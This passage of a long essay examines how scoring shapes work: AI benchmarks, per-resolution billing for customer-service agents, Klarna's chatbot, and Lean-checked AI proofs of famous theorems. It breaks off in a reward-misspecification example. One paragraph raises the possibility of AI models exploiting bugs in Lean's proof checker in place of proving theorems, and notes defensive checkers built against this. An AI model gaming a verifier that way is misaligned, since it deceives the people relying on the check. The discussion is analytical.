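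The 65% average isn't the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Some rubric items were much easier than others, and Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps a test difficult, but it also makes the average an underestimate of what the models can do.

METR found a similar contrast in tasks relevant to AI research. Since 2025 it has estimated the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities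 kept improving exponentially but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar even if its researchers wouldn't adopt it. Even so, the ratings suggest that models have improved at a task no program can check.

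### Whether skill carries over

Researchers disagree about how much of the skill models gain on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

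Forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario expect models to take on very long projects soon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies contradict these forecasts. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this length is 33 times what OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times what Google found for its own. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

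Those ratios don't measure how much skill fails to carry over. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI described METR's original tasks as both easier and more verifiable than its own employees' work, so difficulty might account for part of the gap. Task length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished other work in minutes that takes people hours.

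The index also counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' case. Its automation rate rose about sixfold in under a year, on open-ended projects that people had to judge. Better tools helped, and the rate is still low, at 15.8%, but progress extended to tasks without an automatic check. There is good evidence that models do better on checkable work, but weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without the checkable tasks and compared their open-ended work, which would be needed to find out how much skill carries over.

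### Whether employers change the job

Benchmarks can affect office work even if no employer reads them. Barres and colleagues point out that developers can prioritize anything measurable and improve their models on it. If most office benchmarks supply all the files and ask for a document, developers have more reason to improve how a model writes documents than to teach it whom to ask about a missing file. Their products may then suit the simplified job in the benchmark better than the full job.

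These studies offer very little field evidence that employers go further and reorganise the job itself. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks test models outside the workplaces where people do the jobs, and Barres and colleagues studied descriptions of benchmarks. In estimating the time saved, OpenAI assumed that experts would spend nearly two hours reviewing each document, which would turn part of their job from writing into checking, but this scenario is hypothetical.

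The exception is Epoch, which now partly automates the basic charts it removed from its test. This is one task at one small research group, and Epoch seems to have selected work that models could do rather than redefined the job. It gave models this step after its staff found the results acceptable by their usual standard, and its designers still make the charts that models clutter.

A van hire company might have a model answer emails and draft letters, which would give the clerk more time to inspect vans and talk to customers. Or it might replace the conversation at the desk with an online form that asks for dates and a van size, and come to regard a correctly completed booking as the whole job. To tell which had happened, a researcher would need to know what clerks did before the change, including work that booking records would not show, such as persuading a nervous driver to hire a smaller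 van.

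## Customer service and the meaning of "resolved"

When a van hire company uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages, someone has to decide which conversations went well. This is hard to judge because customers usually stop typing whether they have their answer or have given up. Several software companies that sell these agents now charge for each "resolution", which broadly means a conversation the agent handled without a person's help. The definition of a resolution therefore affects both how the agent is rated and how much the seller earns.

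Customer service software has often cost a fixed amount per staff member who uses it, and Salesforce also offers its AI agents at $2 per conversation, according to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A buyer who pays per resolution instead pays nothing for failures. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, said in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that it now carries much of the risk if Fin performs badly, and that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". Customers benefit from that focus only to the extent that a resolution means a solved problem.

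### What four sellers count

Intercom, Zendesk and HubSpot can all count a case as resolved without the customer confirming that the problem is solved (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*; Zendesk; HubSpot, *Understand the customer agent*). The same is true of Salesforce's Help Agent, according to the rules a company executive explained to Martin.

| Seller | Price per resolution | When silence counts | Later check by an AI model |
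|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | None in the terms |
| Zendesk | Drawn from an allowance | After 72 hours, if the conversation passes the check | Yes, of the conversation's text |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | After 72 hours, if the agent shared a source or performed an action | None in the rules |
| Salesforce | $2 | After two hours in messaging or ten minutes by voice | None in the rules |

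Intercom distinguishes a confirmed resolution, in which the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", from an assumed one, in which she leaves without asking for more help. It charges the same for both. When Fin runs on another company's help desk software, Fin's terms treat a conversation as an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence. Intercom charges if a frustrated customer simply leaves, but not if Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a person. It also doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

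On its own platform, Intercom can charge a company for a resolution even when the customer asked for a person. A company can set Fin to collect details before a handover. If the customer stops replying after Fin asks for those details, the conversation still counts as resolved.

Intercom has publicly misstated its own rule for what counts as a resolution. It told an audience that a conversation wouldn't count if a member of staff replied in the same chat. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a user, bosbeest, asked why staff would ever send such a reply except to solve the customer's problem. Intercom corrected itself in the thread, saying it would still charge if the customer got an answer and didn't ask for further help.

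HubSpot has a similar rule. A conversation that an employee takes over can still count as resolved by the AI agent, unless the customer asked for a person or triggered a handover rule. HubSpot finalizes the result 72 hours after the customer's last message, and a later complaint or transfer request does not change it.

Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules its executive described, though, it charges unless the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a person or leaves almost at once. If a customer stops replying after at least two exchanges, the conversation counts as resolved once the time limit passes. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

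Zendesk has the strictest billing rule of the four, and argues in its marketing that a conversation that simply ends is not a resolution. Under its earlier rules, an AI model checked only whether the agent's reply was relevant. A customer complained in May 2024, in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, that some conversations had counted as resolutions although the user "just left". Since May 2026, once a conversation has gone 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model has assessed whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified", and calls those that fail "contained".

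TechRadar reports that the checking model is Zendesk's own, so the company's software determines whether it gets paid. Buyers can see the result for each conversation and the reason for it, which at least lets them dispute mistakes.

Sellers' success rates are hard to compare when they define "resolved" so differently. HubSpot says its agent resolves 65% of conversations, and Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. The two sites get different questions, and if a customer stops replying for an afternoon, Salesforce could count the conversation as resolved before HubSpot would.

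### A thousand conversations

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations and 600 count as resolved. In 250 of these, the customer confirmed that the answer helped, and in the other 350, the customer stopped replying. If 30% of the customers who stopped replying had given up, 105 of the 600 were failures. The agent then solved 495 problems, which makes its true resolution rate 49.5% rather than the reported 60%.

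At Intercom's price the buyer would pay $594, including about $104 for customers who gave up. Each solved problem would cost $1.20 instead of 99 cents. That might still be much cheaper than paying a person, so the buyer could reasonably accept the error if it knew how large the error was.

The count alone doesn't reveal the size. If *q* is the share of silent customers who gave up, then

problems solved = 250 + 350 × (1 − q)

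The number of problems solved could be anywhere from 250 to 600. The error can also make the worse agent look better. Suppose a second agent gets only 560 resolutions, of which customers confirm 400 and 160 are silent. If 30% of the silent customers gave up, as before, the second agent solved 512 problems, 17 more than the first, but a buyer comparing total resolutions would choose the first.

A check like Zendesk's could help. If the checking model rejected 60 of the first agent's 105 failures and 40 of its 495 successes, 500 verified resolutions would remain. The buyer would then pay for 45 failures instead of 105.

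The rate on the buyer's screen would not reflect this improvement. Until 18 May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions, which would be 50% here. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) adds the contained ones:

automated resolution rate = (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations × 100

The same agent now scores 60%, although the extra ten points come entirely from conversations that failed the check. Zendesk told customers to expect a rise, and the dashboard still lists the two kinds separately. Zendesk says the new figure better reflects how much work the agents handle, but it still uses the stricter definition to charge for them. It is also recalculating up to two years of past results. This keeps the chart consistent, but a report saved last year will show a lower number than the dashboard now gives for the same period.

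The 30% in the example is invented, and the real share surely varies between businesses. One Intercom customer wrote in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) that "a lot" of its assumed resolutions were not resolved, usually where the question was complex or personal. This is one complaint without figures, but any buyer could measure the share by calling some of the silent customers. If 100 of the 350 answered and 30 said they had given up, the true total would probably lie between about 470 and 520. But people who have given up on a company may not answer its calls, so the buyer should also check what it can without asking them, such as whether a promised refund was paid.

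Buyers don't always look this closely. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. These executives have little besides the seller's count of resolved cases to judge a product by.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, was an early and very public test of AI customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat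 inquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna also expected profit to improve by $40 million.

Klarna also reported a fall in repeat inquiries, which better answers should produce. But customers who give up also stop asking, and Klarna was judging its own product while reportedly preparing to go public.

The other figures don't explain how the assistant's work was converted into that of 700 agents. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours. That would require about 2,600 agents, each working 160 hours a month and handling one chat at a time. The figures are consistent if agents handle nearly four chats at once, if the 11 minutes include waiting, or if many conversations were short or ended with a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly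 passed him on to human support. Ivanova quotes him describing it "basically as a filter to get to customer support".

*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, published in The Star in May 2025, carried a Bloomberg interview with Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

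Siemiatkowski gave no figures for quality. He may have been talking partly about Klarna's outsourced human service, since the company had also outsourced more of its work during the lean years when it turned to AI. Either way, the measures in the 2024 announcement had shown no sign of a decline.

The return to human staff was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna started with two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours. It hoped that people like them would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already used through outside firms. The plan would change which people handled customer service, but not necessarily increase the amount of work people did. Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year as people left. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

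*Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that the following month Siemiatkowski presented human help as a VIP service. This is hard to reconcile with offering a person to every customer who wants one. CX Dive reports that by Klarna's third-quarter results in 2025, the company was crediting the assistant with doing the work of 853 agents and saving $60 million. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told the outlet that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

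Klarna has since extended its use of AI. In November 2026, it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products and handles chores through WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). This is a new shopping product, so it doesn't show whether customer service got better or worse. But Klarna evidently did not conclude that customers should deal with less AI. Its 2025 correction mainly concerned access to a person, which had not been among the headline results in 2024.

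### AI assistance for human staff

The evidence of gains is stronger where AI helps human agents instead of replacing them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

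Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed, but the quality of their work fell slightly, which the average doesn't show.

Issues resolved per hour would be a risky measure by itself, because an agent can raise it by hurrying people off the chat. So the researchers also analysed the tone of customers' messages. Customers became politer and asked to speak to a manager less often, whereas rushed customers would probably have done the opposite. Tone is also an imperfect measure, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may still be polite.

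The study covers one company, and its assistant was much less capable than current models. It also can't show what happens when the AI answers alone, because a person read each suggestion and could reject a bad one. HubSpot sells a similar arrangement, in which its AI drafts replies and staff decide whether to send them and remain responsible for what the customer reads. HubSpot charges no credits for these drafts, and they don't count as resolutions for the AI agent.

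### Customers missing from the count

The woman whom the broadband company charged twice would be easy to miss. Suppose an AI agent tells her that her refund will arrive within five working days, but no one has issued it. She writes "Ok thanks" and waits. Intercom counts this as a confirmed resolution. HubSpot's 72-hour limit and Salesforce's much shorter one both run out before the refund is due. Zendesk's checking model would probably pass the conversation, because it judges the text, which shows a clear answer and a contented customer.

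When the money doesn't arrive, Intercom cancels its charge if she returns to the same conversation. Its terms include no such cancellation for a customer who phones instead. This is trimming, one of the three ways scoring changes work, because "resolved" has come to mean that the customer asked for nothing more within a set time.

Chatbots can give confident false answers. Ivanova reports that Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy while talking to a customer, and that the airline had to pay back $880 after arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. This customer pursued the matter, but someone owed $15 might not have, and any rule that treats silence as resolution would then count the case as a success.

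Other customers may stop replying because they can't explain the problem well in writing, don't know they can ask for a person, or have already told the story twice. Staff might notice some of them on the phone or in person. A resolution count doesn't separate them from customers who got what they needed, and they are the least likely to answer a satisfaction survey. A company could find more of them by linking chats to later phone calls, cancelled accounts and complaints to regulators, much as patient surveys in England revealed a gap in the reported waiting times.

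European law now protects access to a person in one field, financial services sold at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool have the right to request and obtain human help before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. EU countries were due to apply the directive from 19 June 2026. It does not cover most everyday complaints, such as a double charge for broadband.

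Outside such rules, customers' access to a person depends on how the buyer sets up the agent. When a customer reaches an employee, the buyer pays for the employee's time and the seller usually loses its fee, so both benefit financially when she doesn't ask for one. They also have reasons to help her, since a business that makes it hard to reach a person may lose customers, and a seller whose agent annoys people may lose the buyer. Intercom advises buyers to have Fin hand over frustrated customers, although it earns nothing when Fin does. That handover still depends on the customer showing her frustration before she leaves.

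## Mathematics checked by computer

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct in every detail, which gives mathematicians an automatic grader that comes very close to measuring what they want. Its best-known use began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

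Alpöge and Claude have now proved it, but not in a form that anyone could read through. As Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, instead of a paper in English. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

### What Lean confirms

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules of logic. For example, the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number becomes the statement that if a = 2j and b = 2k, where j and k are whole numbers, then a + b = 2m for some whole number m. A proof might set m = j + k and cite the rule that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check, confirms that the rule is available and applies. If the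 proof sets m = j + k + 1 instead, the kernel rejects it. A proof that passes holds for every pair of even numbers, whereas the tests in SWE-bench cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of effort. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

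Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that seem to state this, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that turned a hard statement into an easier true one would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

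People can also misread what a passing check covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that these main theorems were checked, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume they were.

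Checking the statement can be a big job. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully, and he thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved. A careless definition would often make such a theorem false and so impossible to prove, but this evidence comes from the same proof people are trying to assess.

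### Certifying the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before anyone had an answer to fit the statement to. By contrast, many SWE-bench tests were written with one particular solution already available.

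The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

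The extra checkers also guarded against cheating by AI models. The models had become good at finding bugs, and some people wondered whether one might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try this without being asked, but people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an invalid proof. The communities used it on the Riemann proof.

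### What a shorter proof adds

Lean accepts a correct proof whether it has thousands of lines or millions, so shortening the Riemann proof would not improve a score based on Lean.

A shorter proof is easier for outsiders to check, though. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A shorter proof is also more feasible for a person to read. At 1,000 lines a day, reading 17 million lines would take over 46 years, while a 76,000-line version would take 76 days.

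A short proof may explain no more than a long one. Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 when people pruned the code. Pruning removes redundant steps, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones contain the main idea.

The mathematician Terence Tao drew attention to this difference on the day of the announcement by listing three new results in order of how "digested" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). All three had Lean proofs. The first, about the Euler equations for fluid flow, also had a proof written for people to read. The second, about the related Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper that still needed proper writing up, though its strategy was broadly clear. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only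 in Lean. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, although mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

### Thurston's argument

*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by the American mathematician William Thurston, is the classic account of why it matters that people understand proofs. "What we are producing is human understanding," Thurston wrote, in a passage that Collas (2026) quotes when discussing AI. In this view, a proof is valuable mainly for the ideas people take from it. Many mathematicians were uneasy when a computer helped to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to know why it was true.

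As a young researcher, Thurston proved strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that outsiders found hard to follow. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, although plenty of interesting questions remained. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston put much more effort into sharing the background and ways of thinking that others needed, and many people joined in.

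That later work drew the opposite complaint. Thurston's article was partly a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had argued in 1993 that a great insight without a complete proof could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) use both arguments to distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked by a mechanical procedure, and an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to occur together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, the existence of such a proof no longer guarantees that anyone has that understanding.

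OpenAI had just proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, but De Toffoli and Duede conclude that it had produced an answer and not yet a real solution. This is partly a dispute over the word "solution", since the theorem is true either way. Their stronger point is that the profession wanted understanding as well as a correct answer when it posed such problems. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for this one, explaining that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

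### The case for putting truth first

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but may never read the proof. Mathematicians also depend on results they haven't studied. Many had proved theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption, even though hardly anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis.

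The value of an answer without an explanation depends on what people believed beforehand. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4, so the answer alone corrected a common belief. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody had seriously doubted this. Most of what researchers could hope to gain from that proof was an understanding of why the result is true.

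People who put truth first can add that explanations will come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. In October theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a forecast that people would eventually produce enlightening accounts of OpenAI's proofs, though this would take time. Aaronson thinks it could take years.

AI can help with this as well. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI. She asked one of OpenAI's models what a central part of the construction achieved, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. According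 to the post that theHigherGeometer quoted, someone else asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. The person who wrote the post wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

The readability problem may therefore come partly from what developers ask for. A certificate makes a result credible even without a good explanation, so a developer in a hurry can leave the explanation for later. Lean can't check whether an explanation is clear or whether the English matches the formal proof, so people will still have to judge both.

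### Problems, credit and training

In early September, days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. The problem had little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their methods work. It was valuable largely for what people would discover while trying to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's argument that slow human proofs build expertise, suggest new directions and document useful dead ends. AI can reach the result without producing any of these.

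The Navier–Stokes proof released in November suggests that this outcome is avoidable. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily, but Tao could recognise their general strategy as one experts had expected to work. Their result was also stronger than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's answer had not ended work on the equations.

Lean can check an answer only after someone has chosen the question. Aaronson observes that everyone in the field who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" now faces the same competition from AI. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts, connect separate areas and decide what is worth asking. These activities depend heavily on judgment, as did the work at Epoch AI where models did worst. Moshkovitz imagines a future that could be wonderful for people with creative ideas, because AI could check those ideas and work out the details.

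Some Lean experts criticise the push to make mathematics checkable. One project aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and its founder has invited people to imagine the next trillion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation if people do it well, but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do "lasting damage".

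It is also becoming harder to say what an author has contributed. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which settled the decades-old question of how quickly a computer can find the shortest way to connect every point in a network. In a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they write that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and they describe their own part as carefully verifying the work, then simplifying and clarifying it.

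A proof checker could take over much of the verifying. Simplifying and clarifying are closer to the work Thurston wanted mathematicians to value alongside proving theorems. If such statements become common, a paper's authors may get credit mainly for making a result understandable. But expectations are also rising. Aaronson mentions another AI-assisted paper from the same month that would have been one of the top results of 2025, and admits almost forgetting it.

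Students have the most at stake, because they have traditionally learned the subject by working on problems that AI can now solve. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Akshay Venkatesh's concern that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (Canonne, 2026) argues that senior computer scientists owe their students a plan. These scientists first have to decide whether society pays them to create knowledge, spread it, train people or solve practical problems.

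Some mathematicians say the tools already improve their understanding. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes using AI to prove theorems and to understand ideas better. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean to improve research and explains how others can check their own papers. Both are established researchers, so their experience may not apply to a student who has never had to find a proof without help.

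Institutions have begun to respond. Tao's *Palomar* (2026) announced a public registry of results verified in Lean, partly because non-experts struggle to tell whether code proves what its authors claim. The registry makes it easier to credit correctness, but rewards for explanation, teaching and good questions are harder to standardise. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to propose changes. Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) lists the evaluation and publication of research among the themes of their five working groups.

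## What the cases share: which values drop out, and who notices

Scores did some good in all eight kinds of work, from law schools to mathematics. The losses are harder to compare, because researchers have measured some of them and critics have only predicted others. The table lists gains and losses, and marks where nobody has measured a loss.

| Work | What the score counted | What lost ground | What improved | Who noticed | What people did |
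|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law schools | Entrants' test scores, reputation, graduates' jobs | Aid for students in need, chances for low scorers, distinct missions | Information for applicants, attention to graduates' jobs | Deans, sociologists | Schools boycotted the list; U.S. News changed its weights |
| English medicine | Waiting times, coded clinical tasks | Follow-up eye appointments, seeing the same doctor, some unpaid tests | Waits, asthma and diabetes care | Inspectors, researchers with patient surveys and records | The NHS retired indicators; Scotland ended the payments |
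| School essays | The mark a person would probably give | Time for science and social studies, before machine grading; no measured loss in writing since | Cost, essays in every tested grade | Teachers, school districts, Perelman | People mark samples and doubtful essays; Texas rescores near-misses |
| Software | Whether code passes its tests | Readable code, fit with the project, leaving working code alone | Fixing of bugs | Project maintainers, METR, OpenAI | OpenAI dropped the benchmark; others wrote stricter ones |
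| Rubric-graded answers | Listed criteria that an answer meets | Conciseness, relevance, accuracy | Completeness, some science scores | Researchers who also had answers judged without the rubric | Researchers dropped, regrouped or reworded criteria |
| Office work | Finished documents and files | Dealing with colleagues, finding information; missing from tests, with no measured loss in workplaces | Evidence of what AI models can produce | Benchmark designers, outside researchers | OpenAI stated the limits of its test |
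| Customer service | Conversations that end without a further request | Customers who give up, access to a person | Speed, payment by result | Some buyers, Klarna's chief executive | Zendesk added a check; Klarna hired people |
| Mathematics | Whether a proof is correct | Explanations that people can follow | Certainty, answers to famous problems | Mathematicians, at once | Mathematicians set up a registry and working groups |

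The list probably overstates how often scoring does harm, because researchers and journalists are more likely to study a score that someone has complained about.

### Which values recur among the losses

Fit with other people's work suffers in all three AI cases where others have to build on the result. Code can pass its tests while ignoring a project's conventions, most office benchmarks leave out colleagues, and Lean accepts a proof that no mathematician can yet use. The grader examines each piece of work by itself, so it misses problems of fit, which appear only when someone else tries to use the work.

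Grading also tends to leave out judgment about whether the task is the right one, because someone has to choose the task before a grader can score the work. Coding agents often changed working code when researchers gave them an outdated bug report, and Lean can't check whether a question was worth asking. The payments to English family doctors did leave some room for this judgment by letting doctors exclude unsuitable patients.

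Unusual needs lose out when everyone is judged on the same scale. A law school that takes a chance on an applicant with a low test score falls behind schools that never would, and one Intercom customer found that conversations marked "resolved" were usually unresolved when the question was complex or personal. One study found the opposite in a medical model trained with rubrics that spelled out what each question called for. Because the reward covered those needs, the model got better at meeting criteria written for the individual case, though it got worse at meeting general ones.

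Some harm appears only after the work has been graded. Hospital patients lost their sight while waiting for follow-up appointments that had no target, and a promised refund can fail to arrive after the chat has counted as resolved. But slow effects don't always go unmeasured. The benefits of treating diabetes build up over years, yet diabetes care improved faster once the NHS paid for it, because doctors could record early signs of success such as blood pressure. Delay is mainly a problem where nobody has found a reliable early sign.

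The evidence on continuing relationships is thin. Only the research on English family doctors measured one directly, and the drop it found was small.

Brevity and relevance declined mostly where AI did the work. Answers nearly tripled in length during rubric training, maintainers rejected some code for being wordy, and the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. A model can add a paragraph in almost no time, while a doctor or a clerk has to spend time on every extra sentence. Students writing for essay software that rewards length are probably the nearest human equivalent.

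Several results don't fit the pattern. Automated grading helped Texas add writing to a test that had none, and nobody has shown that students write worse because of it. AI judges usually preferred a rubric-trained model's creative writing to the original model's. A quality can also decline even when it is one of the criteria, as conciseness did in one set of rubrics because other criteria carried more weight.

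Most of the losses nevertheless don't show up in the document, conversation or appointment that the grader examines, because they come later or affect somebody else. Brevity is an exception because anyone can see how long an answer is, so it is one of the easier qualities to put back into the score.

### A mathematical account of omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when pursuing an incomplete goal is worse than doing nothing. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step to make the reward as high as possible.

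Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (D) and the well-being of the community (W). The total value is

V = A + B + D + W

and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + D² + W² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses up more resources than the one before. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only A + B. Suppose the site starts out diverse and friendly but earns little, and no attribute can fall below zero. With invented starting figures, it could develop like this:

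| Stage | A | B | D | W | Reward (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
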